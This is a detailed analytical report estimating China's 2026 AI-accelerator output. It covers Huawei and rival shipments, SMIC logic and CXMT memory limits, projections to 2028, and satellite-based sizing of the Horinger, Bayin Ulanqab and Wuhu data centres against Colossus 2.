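IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2026, or 28% of the Chinese market, and 678,000 from Nvidia, or 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). These figures imply a market of about 2 million chips in six months. T-Head had 7% of it, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, or about 380,000 chips combined.

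IDC's published figures don't break down Huawei's chips by model. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal about 290,000 H100e if they were all 950PRs and 435,000 if they were all 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate of the year's mix suggests an average of about 0.6 H100e per chip, or roughly 340,000 in total. The other four makers add about 67,000 if their chips match the averages in the first table. The last step below assumes all five makers kept the same monthly pace from July to November.

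| Step | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's count | 2.45 million | 904,000 |
| Huawei, January to June 2026 | 572,000 | about 340,000 |
| T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, January to June 2026 | about 380,000 | about 67,000 |
| The same five makers, July to November 2026 | about 790,000 | about 340,000 |
| Total | about 4.2 million | about 1.65 million |

The table leaves out AMD and the smaller Chinese makers, which together held about 19% of the market in the first half of 2026. Even if all of those chips were Chinese, they would add only 76,000 H100e, at 0.2 H100e each. The assumption of a steady pace could cause a larger error. Huawei shipped just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, so it must have shipped about 500,000 in the second. The increase from that level to 572,000 in the first half of 2026 is therefore much smaller than the year-on-year increase. If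 shipments sped up in the second half of 2026, once the 950DT arrived, the total would rise above 1.65 million.

That pace comes to about 1.14 million Huawei chips a year, and other forecasts for 2026 fall on both sides of it. The research firm DIGITIMES, in *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators for data centres, with Huawei taking more than half, or at least 1.06 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei is 1.5 million. DIGITIMES also puts growth at 136%, which implies only 900,000 high-end chips in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million. The two firms probably define an AI accelerator differently, so combining one's 2025 number with the other's 2026 number would be misleading.

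Revenue is a rougher check. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, AI Directory reports. That is 82 billion yuan, or 1 million to 1.4 million chips at the PR's prices. But 100,000 DTs at the September price would alone bring in 25 billion yuan, so Huawei's forecast either predates the price rises or includes few DTs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Morgan Stanley expects all Chinese suppliers together to earn about $21 billion, which would put Huawei's share at 57%.

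Company results are most useful for the small makers. Hart (2026) reports in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* that Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. If Biren charged about as much per card as Huawei does for a 950PR, it sold between 16,000 and 21,000 cards in those six months, which is more than ChinaTalk's total for the company. At 0.19 H100e each, those cards would add only 3,000 to 4,000 H100e to the national count.

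### Whether Huawei has overtaken Nvidia

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that Ascend had probably passed Nvidia in China. He based this on Huawei's own data and acknowledged that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, 金角财经 reports. Huawei gave neither a percentage nor a method. IDC puts Nvidia ahead by about 100,000 chips for the first half of the year.

Both could be right if they measure different things. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Market share by chip count therefore doesn't show which company supplied more computing power. The 678,000 Nvidia chips would equal about 102,000 H100e if they were all H20s, less than a third of Huawei's total for the period, or 678,000 H100e if they were all H200s, twice Huawei's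 total.

### What could make the count wrong

Confusing chips with dies would cause the largest error in ChinaTalk's total. If the 650,000 910Cs were dies, there would be only 325,000 chips, and the total would fall by about 250,000 H100e. Huawei's own figures are some evidence against this. Huawei rates its CloudMatrix 384 system at 300 petaflops, or 781 TFLOP/s for each of the 384 processors, which matches a complete 910C with two dies. It has supplied more than 1,000 systems of this class. If each had the full 384 chips, these systems alone would contain at least 384,000 910Cs, more than the 325,000 implied by a count of dies.

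Reports of the same disclosure also confuse shipped chips with installed ones. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei had "shipped" more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers, while 金角财经 describes more than 1,000 as deployed. ChinaTalk counts sales without subtracting machines that have not yet started running or have since failed.

Counts of installed chips are rare, but Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, said in August 2025 that the company had deployed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou, with 75.8 EFLOPS of computing power. That is 318 TFLOP/s per card, close to the 16-bit speed of a 910B and less than half that of a 910C, so most of the cards were probably 910Bs. Their total computing power equalled about 77,000 H100e. Assuming that they were all 910Cs would give 181,000.

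The Guizhou fleet also shows how double counting can happen. Huawei makes the chips, builds servers around them and rents out the servers through its cloud. With other designers, a separate server maker often buys the cards and sells complete machines to a telecom carrier or technology firm. The designer, the server maker and the final owner may each report the same accelerators as sales or capacity. Using only the designer's figure avoids this, as long as it includes chips the designer keeps or passes to its parent company. If it covers only outside sales, the count could miss most of T-Head's output.

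Every H100e figure for a Chinese chip is based on a speed that its maker claims or an analyst infers. ChinaTalk notes that no Huawei hardware has yet appeared in ClusterMAX, an independent rating of AI clouds, so its real performance is still an open question. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. Counting each 910C as 0.60 H100e instead of 0.77 would lower ChinaTalk's total by about 109,000 H100e. But the total would then mix measured performance for one chip with rated speeds for all the others, and Nvidia's chips also fall short of their peak in use.

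Makers' comparisons are too vague to fill the gap. Huawei claims nearly three times the performance of an H20 for its Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If the claim refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it implies about 0.45 H100e, a little less than the 0.51 in the table, but it could equally refer to a different precision or a particular model.

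### The roadmap, and keeping chips at home

In September 2025, Huawei announced a three-year schedule for its Ascend chips, beginning with the 950PR in early 2026 (Caixin, *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia*, 2025). A year later it split the next chip, the 960, into two versions, and it now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes the 960DT as the training version. That chip would arrive three quarters ahead of the old schedule. The 970 is due in late 2028.

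Huawei projects that performance will double with each generation. The 960 would then roughly match Nvidia's H100, about five years after the H100 began shipping, and the 970 would come close to Nvidia's B200. These are plans for chips that nobody outside Huawei has tested. The new chips would make unit counts harder to interpret, because one 960 would equal two 950s in H100e and IDC's totals don't separate the two models.

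Huawei can't currently meet demand in China, where the 910C had sold out by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). The company had been looking abroad. In June it was considering putting Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*), and *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), an article in The Straits Times, also mentions Malaysia and Egypt. In September Huawei chose to serve the home market first (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Xu said that supply was still far short of domestic needs and that Huawei had no plans for a full overseas expansion.

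His wording allows for small projects abroad, but almost every Ascend that Huawei ships in 2026 should end up in China, so these shipments can go into the national total without a large deduction for exports. That will no longer hold if Huawei returns to its overseas plans once supply improves.

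## What limits domestic production: wafers, memory and yield

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's accelerator supply in 2026. Export controls affect logic dies, HBM and packaging differently. Chinese factories can make enough logic dies for millions of accelerators a year, but they have barely begun to make HBM, and the foreign stock Huawei has relied on should run out by the end of the year.

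### Logic wafers without EUV

Chipmakers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, whose light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. US and allied export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. DUV can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure. To put lines closer together, SMIC coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the original line, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice turns lines 128 nanometres apart into lines 32 nanometres apart.

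Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found evidence of this method when they took apart a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. The process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's older N6 but half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Each extra patterning step adds cost and the risk of another error. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach 138 million on its next process and 164 million on the one after, though with increasing difficulty. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

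Estimates of advanced wafer capacity differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A Nikkei report, relayed in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), puts the whole country's capacity at fewer than 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

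It is hard to infer SMIC's advanced-chip output from its company-wide results, because most of its business is in older processes. Its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.097 million wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, according to AnySilicon. That equals about 488,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for accelerators, so even 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be only 12% of the total. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*), but the AI-related products that management mentioned were supporting parts such as controller chips, not accelerators.

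*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. That may soon change because, according to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to its rival Hua Hong at the government's direction. Controls that single out SMIC would then have less effect.

### Yield and die size

Yield is the share of a factory's output that works. For defects that fall roughly at random on a wafer, a common approximation is yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that rate to Huawei's two latest accelerators.

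| Per 12-inch wafer | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die (mm²) | 665 | 400 |
| Dies that fit | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies | 14 | 50 |
| Accelerators, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100e | 5 | 13 |

The smaller die more than doubles the computing power from each wafer, even though each 950 is a third slower than a 910C. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison, because the 70% figure is only an example and a maker can sell some damaged dies after switching off the faulty parts.

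At 25 accelerators per wafer, 1.5 million 950s a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month. That is 8% of SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate for 2026 and about a quarter of Nikkei's. Huawei's phone chips need the same capacity, and 40 million of them a year would take about 10,000 wafers a month at the same defect rate. Huawei's accelerators and phone chips together would use about three quarters of the country's advanced wafers, based on Nikkei's estimate.

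Smaller designers could therefore run short of logic wafers even if Huawei does not. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than design capability. That comparison does not include memory, so it is consistent with the view that memory is the tightest limit.

### The dies that TSMC made

Much of Huawei's past output relied on TSMC rather than SMIC. TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of US controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

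These dies could account for every 910B and 910C in ChinaTalk's count. Its 600,000 910Bs have one die each and its 650,000 910Cs have two, which makes 1.9 million dies. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used about 2.4 million dies. Past sales of Huawei chips are therefore poor evidence of how many chips SMIC can make. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks SMIC may have made few or none of these two models.

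By this calculation, about 600,000 of the TSMC dies would be left over, enough for about 250,000 more 910Cs. The 950 needs new dies from SMIC.

### The stock of foreign memory

HBM is a stack of memory dies with thousands of vertical wires running through it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the world supply. In December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on sales of advanced HBM to China. The restriction applies to memory sold separately, so HBM3E, a recent generation, can enter China inside a licensed Nvidia H200 even though a memory maker cannot sell Huawei the same stacks.

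Chinese firms bought heavily before the controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they acquired about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each in the last months of 2024, and its model works out how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 166 million gigabytes.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Allowing for the fifth of packages that fail, these used about 122 million gigabytes.
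- The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 910Cs, again allowing for failures.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used smuggled HBM in some of its 2025 chips, which left enough of the old stock for another 150,000 910Cs. That brings the total for 2026 to 430,000, after which the stock is gone. Huawei cannot use the old stacks in the 950DT because they are too slow and hold too little data.

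The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of this model. Epoch AI treats revenue above the usual level at two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to a quantity of memory at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to a third as much memory.

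### Chinese HBM

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has plenty of factory space but uses little of it for HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM chips. DRAM is also the main memory of ordinary computers. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) gives these estimates for the end of each year.

| End of | All DRAM (wafers a month) | For HBM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
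| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC, is the second Chinese source of HBM. Epoch AI assumes that it makes a tenth as much as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei.

CXMT's yield on HBM3E is only 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, Reuters reported in October. Stacking makes high yields difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers had an 85% chance of being good, 27% of the stacks would work. Raising that chance to 96% would bring the yield to 72%. CXMT could more than double its HBM output this way without new factories, but it would need to manage every manufacturing step more precisely, and US export controls limit its access to the most advanced equipment.

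Memory runs out before logic because, by a rough comparison, a memory wafer supplies fewer accelerators than a logic wafer. Ahmad and Wagner found that CXMT's ordinary DRAM stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, or about 2,650 gigabytes on a full wafer. At a 25% yield, a wafer provides at most 660 gigabytes, enough for about seven 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. The real number is lower because the vertical wires take up space on HBM dies. The logic wafer in the earlier example provides dies for 25 accelerators.

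The phone-type memory (LPDDR) that the 950PR probably uses is much easier to supply. CXMT's latest LPDDR matches foreign competitors' transfer rates, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). At an 80% yield, equipping 750,000 chips with 128 gigabytes each would take about 3,800 wafers a month, just over 1% of CXMT's capacity.

Reports differ on how far CXMT has got with HBM3E. In August, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* relayed a claim that the company was already making it in small quantities and that T-Head and Cambricon were testing it. In late October, a source told Reuters that limited production would begin within two months. The small quantities reported in August may have been samples. One source also said that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. That could be a problem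 for the 950DT, which needs about 1 terabyte a second from each of its four stacks, while standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8.

The shortage is already affecting chip designers. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar raised their prices along with Huawei in September, and that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

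### Packaging

Packaging is China's strongest step in chip production. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. Export controls also don't cover many of the necessary tools, including, according to Epoch AI, the machines that cut wafers into dies and those that align and bond the dies. The controls do cover the machines that fill the vertical holes in a stack with copper, and some of those that etch the holes.

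Assembly could still limit HBM production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, because even good memory dies are useless until they can be stacked reliably. Assembly will also matter more for future accelerators. Huawei's next two generations will use processes only slightly denser than N+3, so most of their gains must come from larger dies or more dies per package. When one of these packages fails, Huawei will lose more logic and more of its scarce memory.

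Huawei also plans to stack logic dies from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but yield is again the difficulty. At the defect rate in the earlier example, 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, so only about 1% of untested pairs would have two good dies. Huawei is starting with phone chips, whose dies are small enough that about 50% of pairs would have two good ones.

### Huawei's output in 2026

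Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the number of chips each source of memory can support. In the H100e column, each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 and each 950 as 0.505.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| HBM stocked in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
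| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 868,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e. The small difference disappears if the 910C runs at 780 TFLOP/s instead of 752. Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the total number but provide 42% of the computing power, so losing that memory would hurt Huawei in 2027 even if the number of chips kept rising.

By the same method, Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e. That is four times as many chips as Huawei, each with six to seven times the computing power, so Huawei's total computing power will be 3.8% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result in December 2025 from simpler assumptions. It estimated that Huawei's total would be under 3% of Nvidia's if Huawei made one million chips in 2026, and about 4% if it made two million.

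The estimate of 1.5 million may be too high. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of the year, so Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach it. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part, because CXMT started late with HBM3E. Without them, Huawei would produce about 750,000 H100e, or 3.2% of Nvidia's output.

### The projection to 2028

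Epoch AI's projection to 2028 covers only accelerators with Chinese HBM, leaving out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. Epoch AI starts from CXMT's planned HBM wafers and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished accelerator, so memory wafers that CXMT starts in late 2026 count towards 2027. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

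On this basis, Huawei's output rises from about 121,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's rises to nearly 100 million, so Huawei goes from about 0.5% of Nvidia's output to about 1%. Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
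| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In the table, the bottleneck moves from memory to the chips themselves. CXMT's new capacity removes most of the memory gap by 2028, while Nvidia moves to denser processes and larger packages that do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Huawei could also use more logic per gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and the supply of logic could become the limit.

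The 2028 ratio for computing power per gigabyte is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have. Reported figures range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap in total computing power stays above 20-fold.

Huawei does better on memory speed, or bandwidth, which often limits inference, so its output is more useful for serving chatbots than its H100e total suggests. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will ship the bandwidth of 300,000 H100s in 2026, or 1.4% of Nvidia's total, and 2.8 million in 2028, or 3.2%. Counting all 1.5 million of Huawei's chips, its bandwidth in 2026 equals that of about 1.2 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's. Per gigabyte of memory, Huawei's chips provide slightly more bandwidth in 2026 than the average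 Nvidia chip.

Smuggling HBM could raise Huawei's projected output but would still leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. That memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### Why other forecasts are higher

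More optimistic forecasts tend to start from factory capacity. TrendForce (2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that China aimed to triple its output of AI processors. Three new plants for Huawei's chips could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Chinese industry observers quoted by Ma expect much greater breakthroughs over the next three years as design, equipment and packaging advance together.

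The two approaches give very different results for Nikkei's target of 100,000 advanced wafers. If that is a monthly figure and every wafer went to 950s, there would be enough dies for 30 million accelerators a year. That equals about 15 million H100e, about 15 times what Epoch AI projects for Huawei in 2028. But at 96 gigabytes each, those accelerators would need 2.9 billion gigabytes of HBM, almost 14 times the 2024 stockpile.

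Investment researchers are also optimistic about memory, but mostly about DRAM as a whole. According to 404K Research's *CXMT Deep Dive*, Nomura expects CXMT to reach 550,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, only 10% more than Wang and colleagues expect. TweakTown reports a forecast of 1.41 million wafers a month for all of China in 2030. Epoch AI tested a more generous case for 2030, with 2 million wafers a month and 30% of them for HBM. In that case, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100e that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

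The forecasts differ mainly in how much working HBM they assume China can make, which depends on how many wafers CXMT allocates to it and how many of the stacks work. A Korean report cited in Wccftech's *China's largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* says that CXMT will allocate 60,000 wafers to HBM, twice what Wang and colleagues estimate for the end of 2026. Ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins, which gives CXMT a reason to allocate fewer. Wang and colleagues already assume that government pressure will overcome some of this reluctance. If CXMT also allocated twice as many wafers as they estimate for 2028, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would rise to about 2% of Nvidia's.

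Huawei's updated roadmap aims for a sevenfold gain in chip performance over two generations, up from fourfold, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Part of the gain comes from lower-precision arithmetic, which an 8-bit measure such as H100e does not fully capture. Even if the full gain counted, each of the later chips would have 75% more computing power than under the earlier roadmap, and the second generation is not due until late 2028.

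Forecasts based on memory supply have been too low before. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, SemiAnalysis expected the HBM shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025, but IDC later counted 812,000. Huawei probably had more foreign memory than the forecast assumed, or used it faster. Smuggling could make forecasts too low again, but the 2024 memory stock will be gone. If the 2028 projection were too low by the same factor of three or four, Huawei's output would still be only 3–4% of Nvidia's.

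## Estimating the size of a single cluster

Production figures give a rough count of the accelerators in China but don't show how many are at each site, and few Chinese operators disclose how large their sites are. Satellite images of cooling equipment can help outsiders estimate this. Tens of thousands of accelerators give off so much heat that operators put the equipment on the roofs or beside the buildings, where it is visible from above. Epoch AI has used such images to help estimate the size of 99 AI data centres worldwide.

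### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Researchers first use news reports, company announcements and filings to find a cluster's approximate location. In China, procurement notices and local government statements can add names and dates. Researchers then look in satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation, which in China often sits inside a building. Together these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

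The cooling units show how much power the building can use, because nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw, and the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. For seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google site in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. The result can be far off if one type of cooler is mistaken for another. Epoch AI once took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft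 building. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power. Operators rarely disclose the type of chip, so Epoch AI infers it from what the owner had bought a few months before the building opened. Epoch AI then converts the chip count to H100e.

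### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, another had no visible cooling, and nothing changed for at least six months. Modern AI servers can need more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, and therefore more cooling, so they left this zone out. They may have missed some accelerators, since Epoch AI notes that some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

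That left four finished buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West, with cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three appear to be running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and others show coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the blades were moving while the satellite took the picture. A local government announcement mentioned a completion filing for the fourth building in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that building will start operating in late December.

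The table reconstructs the calculation from the published figures.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling in four buildings | Satellite images | 286 MW |
| Allowance for empty racks | About 76% of 286 MW | 216 MW |
| Removing the building not yet running | 216 − 46 | 170 MW |
| Number of chips | 170 MW ÷ about 1,500 W | 113,000 |
| Types of chip | Huawei's sales four months earlier | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs |
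| Computing power | 105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 | 82,500 H100e |

Cottier and Bye estimate a total of 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This estimate is not based on the 286 megawatts in their headline figure, so dividing 81,000 H100e by 286 megawatts would make Huawei's chips look 40% less efficient than Cottier and Bye assume.

Cottier and Bye check the result against Huawei's sales, which they put at 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. The chips at Horinger would be about 11% of the stock available to install by August, a believable share for one of Huawei's own main sites. The test is weak because the top of the interval, which would require about 185,000 910Cs, or 20% of sales, is also possible. It is also not fully independent, because Epoch AI used the same sales data to determine which chips to assign to the buildings.

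Official figures for the whole city of Hohhot set a loose upper limit on the size of the Huawei campus there. 廉 (2026) reports that the city's computing capacity passed 125,000 petaflops in the five years to 2025, 96% of it for AI. If that total is a 16-bit figure, the AI share equals about 121,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the campus at 19,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which is well within that limit.

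### What the Horinger estimate depends on

If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the result would fall to 58,000 or rise to 113,000 H100e. The assumption that 76% of racks are filled matters almost as much. That is a reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, which has other operators too, and Huawei may fill a larger or smaller share of its own racks. With every rack full, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e.

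About half of the total comes from one building in the South zone, which Epoch AI counts as operational from 18 August 2026 and estimates at 83 megawatts and 40,000 H100e. Moving fans show that machines inside are producing heat, but not how many racks have servers. If Huawei had only begun to fill that building, the campus would have been closer to 41,000 H100e.

The type of chip can affect the estimate more than anything else. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site in Hebei province with 169 megawatts, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e, because Epoch AI thinks the site uses Nvidia's H20. The risk of assuming the wrong chip is smaller at Horinger, since Huawei owns the chips there and almost certainly designed them.

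Epoch AI also estimates that the running part of Horinger cost $6.4 billion. It multiplied IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, the same rate it uses for American sites, so the figure is not evidence of Chinese prices. At the price per chip of China Mobile's Jiashan centre, 113,000 accelerators and their share of the buildings would cost 14–28 billion yuan ($2.1–4.1 billion).

### Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu

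Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and a Huawei campus in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. Epoch AI's separate figures for the sites differ more than that description suggests.

| Site | IT power in use | H100e | Chips Epoch AI assumes | Projected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
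| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 910C | 388,000 (late 2027) |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 910C, some 910B | 141,000 (early 2028) |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 | H20, 910B, 950PR, 910C | 151,000 |

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives a figure for Bayin Ulanqab that is 52% above Horinger's, but much of the difference may come from different assumptions. The site's description mentions no deduction for empty racks, and its totals work out to about 1,370 watts per chip, compared with about 1,500 at Horinger. With Horinger's assumptions, Bayin Ulanqab would come to about 80,000 H100e, nearly the same as Horinger.

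Ownership at Bayin Ulanqab is uncertain too. VNET provides the buildings, and Epoch AI labels ByteDance's ownership of the chips "speculative". The estimate implies about 162,000 910Cs in operation by December 2025, a quarter of the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count. If ByteDance had installed H20s instead, the same power would support only about 42,000 H100e. The site therefore shouldn't be added to a national total that already includes Huawei's sales or ByteDance's fleet.

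Changing the assumed mix of chips can greatly change a cluster's estimated size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that its estimate for Wuhu fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November 2026, while the site's power hardly changed. Epoch AI had replaced most of the 910Cs in its model with other chips, including about 84,000 H20s. Those H20s presumably belong to companies other than Huawei, since Nvidia would need a US licence to supply Huawei. The new estimate is well below Horinger's, contrary to Cottier and Bye's article six days later, but still within Horinger's 90% interval. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* reports that local subsidies pay for up to 30% of the chips at Wuhu.

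### Comparison with the largest American site

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the world's largest known AI data centre. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of its computing power, which is consistent with the 1.11 million H100e given in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, last updated in August 2026. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million, reducing Horinger's share to 5.5%. Opening Horinger's fourth building would bring the share back to 7% if Colossus 2 stopped growing.

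Colossus 2 uses 7.3 times as much power as Horinger and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, so it has about 18 times as much computing power. A separate analysis, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), found a similar difference in efficiency, with Nvidia's system doing 2.6 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's comparable 384-chip system. Epoch AI rates Colossus 2's B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100e each. If they were rated at 2.3, which is closer to the chip specifications used earlier, Horinger would have 6% of Colossus 2's computing power.

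The American figure is also more reliable, because SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing gave the number of processors and the power for successive stages of the site, while Huawei has not published a processor count for Horinger.

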